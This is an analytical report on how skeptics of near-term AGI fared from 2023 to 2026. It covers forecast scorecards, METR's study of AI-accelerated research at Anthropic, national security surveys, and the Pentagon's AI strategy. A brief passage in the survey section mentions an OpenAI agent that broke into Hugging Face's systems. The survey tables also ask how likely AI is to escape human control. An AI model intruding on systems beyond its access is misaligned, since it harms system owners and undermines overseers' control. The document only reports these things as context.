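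The idea that AI had stopped improving became less convincing within about five months. In November, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR called this on trend, although the plausible range ran from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes and OpenAI had to approve the report. Google and OpenAI then released stronger models, and by the end of December some technology commenters were saying that AGI had arrived. The longest time horizon reached roughly 17 hours in April 2026, according to Globaia, though METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

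By June 2026, *Foreign Affairs*, which had published Horowitz and Kahn, reflected the new mood. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*, the magazine's podcast host spoke of "the breakneck pace of AI progress". Some skeptics did not change their minds. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026, Marcus wrote in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that his doubts about short timelines were no longer a minority view.

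### The bubble argument

The claim that AI companies could never earn back what they were spending lasted longer, because a better model doesn't refute it. In a bubble, investors pay far more for assets than future profits can justify. Naked Capitalism's *The AI Bubble and the U.S. Economy* (2025) cited that summer's disappointments as evidence that AI investment was a bubble. American Affairs' *Understanding the LLM Bubble* (2026) argued that shareholders' gains and the repayment of data-center investors both depended on AI rapidly automating a wide range of jobs.

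The gap between spending and revenue was large. In November 2025 Altman said OpenAI's revenue would reach an annual rate of over $20 billion by the end of the year, and that the company had committed to spending about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Spread evenly, that is $175 billion a year, almost nine times the revenue.

Harris Kupperman, a hedge fund manager, tried to show that such a gap could not close. Netflix earned $39 billion a year from 300 million subscribers, or $130 each. He calculated that, at that price, AI companies would need 3.69 billion paying customers to make a normal profit on their data centers, which implies revenue of about $480 billion a year.

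The result depends heavily on the price. At $20 a month, the companies would need 2 billion customers. If employers paid $2,000 a year for each worker who used AI, 240 million workers would be enough. Whether employers would pay that much depends on how much work the AI can do, so Kupperman's calculation partly assumes that AI will remain about as valuable as television. But investors might lose money even if AI is capable, because competition could keep prices low.

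A crash could have serious consequences even for people who don't own shares. *AI’s Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble* (Bateman and Zitron, 2025) discusses a possible American recession and financial contagion abroad. In his November 2025 essay, Lindsay warned that a sudden retreat from AI could be worse for global security than any "intelligence explosion". He worried about the timing because China was preparing for a possible war over Taiwan and American politics was badly polarized.

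Lindsay doesn't explain in detail how a crash would weaken security, but the 2008 financial crisis is a precedent. It enlarged the American deficit, and in 2011 Congress passed a law that forced cuts to planned defense spending. A crash could also bankrupt suppliers that the armed forces had come to rely on. Lindsay's comparison with an intelligence explosion is much harder to accept, because it depends on his view that AGI has almost no chance of appearing. Someone who gave AGI even a 10 percent chance might consider it a greater danger than a crash.

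### What share prices can show

A crash in AI shares would be weak evidence that AGI was far away. Investors try to estimate future profits, which can fall while AI improves. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model so good and cheap that technology shares lost about $1 trillion in value. Obsolete calculates that processing a million tokens, or fragments of words, cost $37.50 with GPT-4 and $3.44 with GPT-5. OpenAI would therefore have to sell about 11 times as many tokens with GPT-5, the better model, to earn the same revenue.

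The dot-com crash is a similar case. The Nasdaq Composite, a U.S. stock index with many technology companies, lost nearly 80 percent of its value between 2000 and 2002, but internet use kept growing every year.

Rising prices are equally weak evidence that AGI is near. Aschenbrenner's fund made 47 percent after fees in the first half of 2025, according to Transformer, but an investor could profit from chip companies even if AGI never arrives. Mowshowitz pointed out that AI shares did not fall when GPT-5 came out. That is a fair reply to the claim that investors lost faith that August, but it is weak evidence of how good the model was.

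A long slump could still slow AI progress, because the companies need investors' money for chips and data centers. The skeptics' forecast of a later AGI could then come true for financial reasons, even if they were wrong about the technology.

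## How the skeptics' predictions fared from 2023 to 2026

Dated predictions are easier to check than the gloom that followed GPT-5's release. Skeptics and believers have both made enough of these predictions since 2023 for a rough scorecard, although many of the most important ones concern 2027 or later.

Every claim here is judged by the speaker's own definition and deadline. If the speaker set no deadline, the claim is judged against the state of AI in early December 2026. A claim whose deadline has not passed stays open, however right or wrong it looks today. Claims about what AI can do are judged separately from claims about how people would use it.

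| Who and when | Claim about capability | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Models will outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026. | Exams, programming and office work | Right for the first two, not yet for office work |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | AGI by 2027 is plausible. | AI that can do an AI researcher's job | Open until the end of 2027 |
| Kannegieter, August 2024 | Models can't reason beyond their training data, and fixing this will take a long time. | Problems that nobody had solved | Wrong |
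| Kannegieter, August 2024 | Tools and step-by-step working won't overcome the models' limits. | Gains from these methods | Mostly wrong |
| Kannegieter, August 2024 | Made-up answers stand in the way of AI researchers. | Whether models still make things up, and whether they lead research anyway | Half right |
| "AI 2027" authors, April 2025 | AI will improve at the scenario's pace during 2025. | The authors' own grading | Too fast |
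| Lindsay, November 2025 | The chance of AGI in 2027, 2030 or 2041 is about zero. | One system that beats people in all cognitive areas | Open |
| "AI 2027" authors, November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. | Whether a company would choose AI over the best human team | Open until the end of 2027 |

### The obstacles Kannegieter listed

Kannegieter's claims are easy to check because they were unusually specific. He reported that GPT-4 never got above 10 percent accuracy in arithmetic once the numbers reached five digits, and that a model trained on "A is B" usually couldn't work out that B is A. He concluded that models match patterns without learning the underlying rules. He thought fixing these failures would take new tools and more time than Aschenbrenner allowed, though he did not call them unsolvable.

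About two years later, in November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. In October, OpenAI's models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus.

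OpenAI's November 24 proof is even harder to explain as pattern matching. It shows that the fastest possible method for multiplying two very large n-by-n grids of numbers takes about n^2.25 steps. Many researchers had expected n^2, so a model that only repeated their view would have given the wrong answer.

Mathematics is a favorable case because a computer can check every step of a formal proof, and a model can keep trying until one passes. Kannegieter himself noted that AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, could learn from clear wins and losses, but that most tasks lack such a "reward criterion". That remark has held up much better than his claim about reasoning, since the best models of 2026 still don't do ordinary office work to an employee's standard.

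Kannegieter's argument about "unhobbling" failed sooner. Unhobbling was Aschenbrenner's term for methods that unlock abilities a model already has, such as giving it tools or letting it work through a problem in steps. Kannegieter replied that a model with tools still couldn't choose the right one, and that working in steps requires the right questions along the way. About six weeks after his article appeared, OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained to reason in steps before answering. Kannegieter was right that scale alone would not be enough, but Aschenbrenner's forecast also relied on unhobbling.

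Kannegieter warned that good training data might run out around 2028. It is too early to tell whether it will, but a shortage would matter less if models can learn from problems with checkable answers.

He was half right about hallucinations. Models still confidently present false findings, as GPT-6 Astra did in Epoch AI's tests. But he expected that a research system that made things up even occasionally would become useless, because it would build on its own errors. Human supervision and automatic checks have been enough to make such systems very useful.

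Kannegieter also cited a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50 percent chance of automating complex work such as AI research by 2060. He warned that the survey might be biased toward early dates, but 2060 now looks far too late.

### AI's share of AI research

Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. Anthropic also estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The second figure is more informative because code is only part of research, but it relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models, and the company benefits from looking advanced.

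The best outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks roughly twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI.

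The estimate is very uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the method used to analyze the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence its researchers found most informative.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on that project, compared the findings with Anthropic's safety policy. The policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", roughly double the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks the company already has.

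This outcome is the most damaging to skepticism about timing, because Aschenbrenner's scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research. Lindsay called taking humans out of the development loop "a big if", and humans are still in it, though they are doing less of the work.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that faster AI research shows only that AI research is speeding up. People with long timelines often accept that AI may automate its own development, but expect it to stall afterwards for lack of data from other fields. METR's findings are not evidence for or against this. Tadepalli also suspects that Anthropic progressed faster partly because it had more chips for experiments. METR ruled out the explanation that computing power for training grew faster, but computing power for experiments is a different input.

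### Forecasts for 2027

Aschenbrenner's forecast will be hard to judge even after 2027, because he called AGI by that year plausible, which could be true even if it doesn't happen. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2028, critics can fairly fault him for telling governments to act as though it would.

"AI 2027" has a similar problem. Co-author Eli Lifland said on AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. Kokotajlo therefore saw about an even chance that events would take longer than in the scenario.

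The scenario also made many smaller predictions that people can now check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and they raised this to about 75 percent in July. At 65 percent, the progression from fully automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario placed in 2027, would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75 percent, it would end in late 2028.

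The group's later forecasts moved in both directions, and they concern different milestones.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superintelligence, in the scenario | End of 2027 |
| Around January 2026 | Automated coder, Kokotajlo's median | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder, Kokotajlo's median | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, Kokotajlo | 50 percent chance before 2029 |
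| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, the whole group | Probably 2027 |

An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. A superhuman AI researcher is harder to achieve, because the company would have to prefer it to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

In January 2026 the Irish Examiner reported the later dates as a retreat, under the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. By April the group was moving back toward earlier dates. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) had concluded in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that the length of coding tasks AI could handle was doubling about every four months, not the five and a half Kokotajlo had previously assumed. They relied heavily on METR's time horizons. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo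 and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knew what time horizon would amount to an automated coder, and by then they preferred to estimate how much AI speeds up programmers.

METR's study of Anthropic prompted the largest revision. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used it in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI had multiplied the pace of progress by about 1.7. That put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the "AI 2027" scenario, even though measured progress had lagged behind the scenario. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speedup below 4 percent. If METR is right, even the people best known for predicting rapid progress had badly underestimated it. They now give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

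Skeptics can fairly object that a forecast that moves by years within months is a poor basis for a defense plan. But as Axios' *First look* explains, the group's July 2026 proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 is a recommendation to slow AI development, not another revision of the forecast.

Forecasts with probabilities are easier to score. A common method squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50 percent. Suppose their forecasts are 20 and 60 percent. If this doesn't happen, Erdil will score 0.04 and Kokotajlo 0.36. If it does, Erdil will score 0.64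 and Kokotajlo 0.16.

Lindsay's forecast of "approximately zero" will get either almost the best possible score or almost the worst. That makes it very risky, though his strict definition of AGI makes it much safer.

A few other claims can be checked soon. On September 13, 2026, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson wrote in *AI will not "launch" again* that AI would not "launch" within six months (Bryson 2026), but it is unclear what would count as a launch. Erdil's predictions for 2027 are much easier to check. He expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, although his median date for full automation is 2040.

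### Predictions about use and war

Skeptics' predictions about adoption and military effect have held up better, partly because many of them concern slow processes and are too early to disprove.

| Who and when | Claim | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI will be writing 90 percent of code in three to six months. | Anthropic's own code | Too early |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, April 2025 | AI will change economies over decades. | Effects across the economy | Open |
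| Lindsay, November 2025 | States that expect too much of AI may stumble into long wars that it fails to win. | The war with Iran | Fits so far, but the cause is unproven |
| Shanahan, February 2026 | Language models are not ready for fully autonomous weapons. | Reliability tests since then | Holds up so far |

Amodei's forecast was about code in general, and Anthropic is a very favorable test case. Even there, the clearest company-wide figure above 90 percent is for September 2026, 18 months after he spoke, though the company may have passed 90 percent earlier. This fits the pattern Todd (2026) suggests in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, that what AI company leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

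Lindsay published his warning about long wars three months before the war with Iran began, and the lack of a victory so far fits it. But leaders may have expected too much of bombing rather than of AI, so confirming his theory would require evidence that they went to war, or kept fighting, because they expected too much of AI.

The skeptics' claim that AI models are not ready for use in autonomous weapons could become false as models improve. For now, even the best models behave differently from one test to the next, and no one has shown that they can handle an enemy who is trying to deceive them.

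Nobody can yet test the more ambitious claim that armed forces would struggle to use a superintelligence. Andrea Castagna, an AI policy researcher in Brussels, told the Irish Examiner that having a superintelligent military computer would not mean being able to integrate it into 20 years of strategic documents. That is plausible for a peacetime ministry, but the computer might be able to help rewrite the documents.

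Some people now expect highly capable AI soon but doubt how useful current models are. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, yet he still argues in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) that today's models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive in real jobs. He thinks it is completely wrong to look at GPT-6 and conclude that it could automate all office work.

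### Who changed their minds

Patel is the clearest example of a skeptic who changed his mind. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now thinks AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he attributes the change to three months of debate and to AI's progress in fields where a computer can check the answers.

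Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of falling for hype. He now says he underestimated the rate of progress. Tadepalli, by contrast, at first largely endorsed METR's findings but grew less comfortable with what people were inferring from them.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many people should have revised their views months earlier, since the companies had been openly describing their own acceleration. He also worries that some are now overreacting, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50 percent.

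The headline of Croxton's November 19 article in *Defense One* quotes someone saying "I was seriously wrong" but doesn't name them, so it isn't evidence that any particular national security skeptic has changed their mind. The article is about AI speeding up research and the possibility of a runaway loop. Patel, Todd and Tadepalli are commentators on AI, and none of them made the skeptics' case about war.

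Jack Shanahan's record doesn't show that he abandoned his skepticism about near-term AGI, a change that would carry weight with officers. His 2026 warnings about autonomous weapons and about cutting human review short are consistent with his earlier work on Project Maven. In both, he favored AI that helps people over AI that replaces them. Those statements contained no AGI forecast that the results of 2026 could have disproved.

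### The risk of easy targets

Choosing only the worst predictions from one side of a debate can make that side look foolish. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, collects optimistic forecasts that failed or are still open. It begins with Herbert Simon and Allen Newell's 1958 prediction that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, when it actually took 39. The site has no matching list of things people said computers would never do.

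The skeptics are just as easy to embarrass. In December 2025, Cole Donovan described AI as "bad at math," which was probably the worst-timed remark of the debate, but his comparison with fusion did not depend on it.

A subtler bias is that scoring favors vague predictions unless it accounts for how specific they are. Kannegieter has the worst score of the skeptics largely because he named specific obstacles and cited numbers. Horowitz and Kahn wrote only that AGI "might not exist", which no result can contradict.

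Todd's approach is fairer because he compared his own forecasts with those of several groups over the same 18 months. He found that the general public and superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Todd has argued for short timelines himself and chose which forecasts to score, so this is not a neutral test. Still, the finding about superforecasters should worry defense ministries, because skill at predicting wars and elections apparently didn't carry over to AI.

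*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates claims about where AI is heading from claims about how fast and how far it will go. The skeptics who said that language models could not reason were wrong about the direction. The dispute over speed is still open, though the evidence of late 2026 has moved toward the view that AGI is imminent. The claim most important to national security, that even a large lead in AI would not let one state impose its will on all others, has not been tested, because no state has had such a lead.

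## How much influence the skeptics kept

How much influence skeptics kept is a separate question from whether they were right about AGI. Surveys can show how many people in national security share their views at a given moment. Job histories show who was in a position to shape policy, and official documents show which ideas ended up in it. These records are weaker evidence of who influenced policy, because an idea in a document may have come from somebody else.

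Even in 2023, critics worried that they were losing ground. That September, a Carnegie Endowment article said that ideas about superintelligence were gaining prominence in high-level policy discussions. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, had referred to the threat of superintelligent AI. President Biden had recounted an Oval Office meeting about whether AI could "overtake human thinking and planning".

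### A survey of 111 practitioners

The most relevant survey comes from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) questioned 111 practitioners and experts between April 30 and July 15, 2026, for *AI and the Future of National Security*. Of these, 87 percent were current or former US government employees, typically with about ten years of service. Nearly half of that group had served in the Pentagon.

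The survey defined an "AGI-like" system as one with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, which is a fairly demanding definition.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| When will AGI arrive? | Median best guess 2032; 63% said by 2032 and 80% by 2035 |
| When will superintelligence follow? | Median best guess 2038; twenty respondents said never |
| Would reliable warning signs come before AGI? | 39% were confident and 39% skeptical |
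| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Median 33%; the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75% |
| How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe that kills over 10 million people before 2050? | 26% of respondents said at least 10% |

Very few respondents agreed with Lindsay, who puts the chance of AGI in 2030 or 2041 at about zero. But most didn't share Aschenbrenner's timetable of 2027 either. The median was 2032, so at least half chose a date five or more years after his.

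The clearest doubters are the twenty respondents, 18 percent of the sample, who said superintelligence would never follow AGI. According to the survey report, 81 percent expected superintelligence within ten years of AGI. That figure presumably leaves out the twenty, because otherwise almost nobody could have expected a slower transition. If so, only about two thirds of all respondents expected superintelligence to follow that quickly.

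Other respondents rejected the idea of planning around AGI. One wrote, "I don't think AGI/ASI are useful constructs to inform policy." Another argued that the government could improve its capabilities without deciding how likely AGI was, which is close to Horowitz and Kahn's position. A few accused AI companies of manipulating the definitions to attract investment. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call these people "a vocal minority" but don't say how many there were.

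### Doubts that most of them shared

The skeptics' other arguments kept much more influence. In their written answers, respondents widely agreed that current models are error-prone and should support expert judgment instead of replacing it. Many thought hallucination was built into the technology, and one wanted to keep AI out of national security decisions altogether.

Respondents also worried about depending on the companies that sell AI. They said the government has too few technical experts and can't test frontier models independently, so officials have to take many claims on trust. One complained that companies say everything is possible while their models "fail drastically in NatSec settings today". Several preferred information sharing with industry over a Manhattan Project, which they feared would make the government more reliant on a few firms.

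When asked what would hold back military use of AI, respondents mentioned untrained staff, incompatible data systems and slow purchasing. Horowitz and Kahn had identified much the same obstacles in 2025. One respondent said leaders overestimate what AI can do soon and underestimate how hard it is to fit language models into military equipment.

Most of these practitioners seem to have accepted part of the skeptical case but rejected its forecast. These positions are compatible, since an officer can think both that today's models are too unreliable for targeting and that AGI will arrive in six years.

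Jack Shanahan, the retired general who ran Project Maven, co-wrote the survey's foreword with Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive. They recall from the Pentagon's early experience that algorithms fail where data are poor, testing is weak and the stakes are highest. But they say that AI could be extraordinarily powerful, and that the national security community has largely judged it correctly. Co-writing the foreword doesn't mean Shanahan accepts every forecast in the survey, but it makes it hard to argue that he dismisses advanced AI.

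### Who answered and who didn't

The survey can't show what the average national security official thinks. The institute sent 350 invitations through its professional networks and asked participants to suggest others, so people who already cared about AI were more likely to take part. More than 93 percent of participants had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. A bigger sample doesn't correct for a skewed invitation list, though the foreword says the sample size was meant to keep the audience from being too biased in either direction.

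The bias could be large. About 70 of the 111 respondents, or 63 percent, expected AGI by 2032. Nobody knows what the other 239 people invited think. If, hypothetically, only 30 percent of them agreed, the share among everyone invited would be 41 percent, and the headline finding would no longer be a majority.

The respondents agreed almost unanimously that the national security world underestimates the pace of AI. One wrote that it "does not yet feel the AGI", and another that "we are fighting the war of 2023 still". Many officials outside the sample may therefore be skeptics, or may not have thought about near-term AGI.

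The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey as a partner. The survey's authors say that supporters don't determine their conclusions, and they published their method and its limits in unusual detail. The partnership may still have affected who agreed to answer and which questions seemed important.

Some of the forecasts were also careless. Respondents gave an early, a middle and a late date for each event, and 17 of them put the dates in an impossible order. The authors kept the middle dates and dropped the others.

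The institute's publicity overstated its data. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Tkeshelashvili as saying that respondents were "very confident" AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median probability respondents gave was 33 percent, so the typical respondent thought this would probably not happen.

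Mauro's article notes that the survey opened soon after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos and closed just before an OpenAI agent broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Several respondents said they had already shortened their timelines in recent months. No earlier survey of the same group exists for comparison, so these remarks are the survey's only direct evidence of a trend.

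### Two surveys that asked something else

The Council on Foreign Relations published a larger survey in July 2026, Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*. It collected 362 responses from April 30 to June 16, mostly from council members, and asked how many actors would be able to build frontier AI by 2035. Some 54 percent expected the ability to spread to dozens of states and other groups, 46 percent expected only two or three actors to have it, and few chose anything in between.

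The majority view supports skeptics who doubt that anyone can keep a lead for long, but it depends on the oldest respondents. People aged 65 or over made up 41 percent of those who gave their age, and only 32 percent of them expected frontier AI to stay concentrated. Among the 129 respondents aged 35 to 64, about 57 percent expected this. The age gap doesn't show which group is right, but a sample with fewer older members might have produced the opposite majority.

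Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future*, suggest that the split comes from a disagreement about scaling. Only a few actors will be able to afford better AI if it keeps requiring more data and chips, but many more will if somebody finds a cheaper way to build it. A respondent could take either side and still believe that AGI is close.

CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order* survey can't be used to count AGI skeptics, because it had no question about whether or when AGI will arrive. The answers also don't show whether a lead would be decisive, because if two or three actors could build frontier AI in 2035, they might deter one another. Respondents did think AI would matter a great deal. Nearly 70 percent expected AI laboratories to gain more political leverage from it than any other nonstate group, and only 5 percent thought domestic institutions would keep pace.

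The third survey is older and covers AI researchers, not national security experts. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, asked 475 of them whether scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, and 76 percent said this was unlikely or very unlikely. Salvaggio (2025) used this result in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* to argue that policymakers should stop acting as though AGI were near.

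The title claims more than the survey found. The question was about a method rather than a date, so a researcher who expected AGI in 2028 through some new method could have been among the 76 percent. The Decoder reports that 67 percent of the participants worked in academia, where fewer people see the laboratories' unreleased models. Officials could reasonably weigh the result in early 2025, but by late 2026 it was a poor guide because the best models no longer relied on scale alone.

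### Where the skeptics worked

Four well-known critics of the imminence view had these jobs:

| Person | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Horowitz | Pentagon | University of Pennsylvania | University of Pennsylvania, with posts at CFR and a consulting firm |
| Colin Kahl | Pentagon until July, then Stanford University | Stanford University | Stanford University |
| Jack Shanahan | Retired from the Air Force | Retired | Retired; co-wrote the survey's foreword |
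| Jon Lindsay | Georgia Institute of Technology | The same | The same |

Horowitz had the most direct influence on policy. He took leave from Penn in 2022 to run the Pentagon's Office of Emerging Capabilities Policy, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Perry World House director returns to Penn* (2024). In July 2023 he became the first deputy assistant secretary for force development and emerging capabilities, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapons policymaker departs for academia*. He left in 2024. WestExec's *Michael Horowitz* lists him as a senior adviser to that consulting firm, a professor, and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations.

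MeriTalk says he played a key part in overhauling Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons. He also wrote the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of international norms that some 58 countries had joined by November 2024, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette. China and Russia had not joined.

Both documents concern weapons and military AI that already existed or were close, and someone who expected AGI in 2027 could have supported everything in them. They are therefore not evidence that doubts about AGI guided policy in 2023. Horowitz published his best-known argument against planning around AGI in 2025, after he had left.

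He also had colleagues in government who thought differently. Salvaggio describes a 2025 interview with Ben Buchanan, who had been Biden's special adviser on AI, in which the definition of AGI kept changing, from a system able to do almost any cognitive task a human can to one that could replace people in cognitively demanding jobs. Buchanan was vague about what AGI meant, but he still treated it as a serious subject for the White House.

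Horowitz and Kahl probably lost most of their direct influence on American policy when they left government. But former officials still testify, advise companies and write for journals that current officials read, and many return when their party wins an election. Their departure is poor evidence that anyone rejected their views on AI, because Kahl was a political appointee who left after two years and Horowitz had a university job waiting for him.

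### The Pentagon's strategy

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the Pentagon's current AI strategy on January 9, 2026. The six-page memorandum from the Department of War (2026) never mentions AGI. It directs the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force and sets up seven "Pace-Setting Projects", ranging from drone swarms to the GenAI.mil chatbot service. It also requires the department to be able to field new commercial models within 30 days of public release.

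Several of the skeptics' priorities appear in it, while others are missing or reversed.

| What skeptics had asked for | What the strategy does |
|---|---|
| Put existing AI to use | Makes this the main goal and requires monthly progress reports |
| Connect separate data systems | Gives offices seven days to justify refusing a request for data |
| Hire technical talent and train staff | Uses special hiring and pay powers, but says nothing about teaching staff when to distrust AI |
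| Change the organization, not just the software | Tells units to redesign their work as if AI had always existed |
| Test systems carefully before relying on them | Lists testing and certification among possible "blockers" to remove |
| Stop treating AI as a race | Calls military AI a race "for the foreseeable future" |

Horowitz and Kahn could welcome the first four rows, with some reservations about training. Khlaaf and Shanahan would find the fifth alarming, especially given the strategy's claim that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Skeptics who think current AI is useful but unreliable therefore got the speed they wanted, but not the caution.

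The lack of any mention of AGI doesn't show that Hegseth doubts it. Most of the deadlines in the memorandum fall within six months, and someone who expects AGI in 2028 would have little reason to include it in a plan for the next six months. The strategy also describes frontier models as improving every day and says AI will redefine military affairs within a decade, which few committed skeptics would write.

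Later documents have the same emphasis. The Department of the Navy says in its own strategy that it wants an "AI-first" fleet and plans to pick its most promising AI projects and evaluate them quickly for wider use. Before it became the Super Intelligence Office, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office described its director's job as "accelerating adoption across every echelon."

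The strategy says it follows the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which also left AGI out. But the plan included a measure that both skeptics and believers could support, requiring government scientists to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

### What the intelligence agencies wrote

Klippenstein (2026), in *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?*, found no mention of superintelligence in two official threat assessments. In their 2026 Annual Threat Assessment, the intelligence agencies say that AI will have a significant impact on national security and that humans must keep control of it. The Department of Homeland Security says in an assessment that AI is "adding layers of complexity" to threats such as disinformation, cyberattacks and chemical weapons. Klippenstein, a journalist who considers the extinction debate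 overblown, concludes that the agencies see AI as magnifying existing dangers.

That is a fair reading of the homeland security assessment, but it dates from autumn 2024, so it doesn't cover how officials saw the models of 2026. The more recent intelligence assessment says that engineers must reduce the risks of AI autonomy before anyone deploys such systems broadly. That is a concern about control, though not a prediction of a machine uprising, and Klippenstein makes too little of it.

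Public assessments are also unlikely to contain an unusual forecast, because eighteen agencies have to agree on the wording and the most sensitive judgments stay in classified versions. So although the agencies have not publicly endorsed the view that AGI is imminent, the skeptics can't conclude that the agencies have rejected it.

Klippenstein also quotes a report on threats to civilization, written for Homeland Security, in which RAND argues that AI could add chaos to existing problems and that this "does not require the development of superintelligent or supercapable AI". This is a good reason to prepare for current AI, but it isn't a forecast that superintelligence is far off.

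### The order and the withdrawal of June 2026

In June 2026 the government began to treat the most capable models as a security problem in themselves. An executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to these models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly disclaimed any licensing requirement.

On June 12, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* recounted these events and argued that the result was a licensing system in practice.

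These decisions don't fit the view that frontier models are mostly hype. A government that thought so would have little reason to force a leading American company to pull its best products for more than two weeks. But the decisions are compatible with doubt about AGI. An official could fear that a model would help hackers break into power stations without believing it was close to matching people at everything.

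The administration may have had other motives for the withdrawal. It had been fighting Anthropic since February over limits on military use, and forcing the company to take its models off the market would demonstrate the government's authority. But the request to OpenAI suggests that the concern went beyond one company. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework, so outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered.

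Also in June, according to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, a presidential memorandum told the Pentagon to bring in frontier models faster for troops and intelligence analysts. The government was therefore slowing the public release of powerful models while speeding up their military use. This makes much more sense if it considers the models both valuable and dangerous than if it considers them overrated.

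### Emil Michael and the "doom loop"

On September 10, 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, became the most senior defense official to publicly push back against the AI warnings spreading that month. Jacob Coxon, the former Anthropic engineer, had written that there would soon be "superhuman systems that can hack anything", and his post had drawn more than 150 million views. Michael called this kind of thinking a "doom loop". According to Claims Journal, he linked it to "fear of data centers, fear of change" and to predictions that AI would put 40 percent of Americans out of work.

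Coxon had made one claim about what AI would soon be able to do and another about whether it would kill people. Michael rejected the second but, in his reported remarks, did not dispute the first. Someone who expected superhuman hacking systems next year could still share Michael's faith that markets and cooperation would limit the harm.

His other statements suggest that he takes the models' abilities seriously. In June he called their weaponization concerning, as Stassis reported. At the September conference he again insisted that the Pentagon must be able to use AI for all lawful purposes, "in an unconstrained way", so he probably thinks it is useful.

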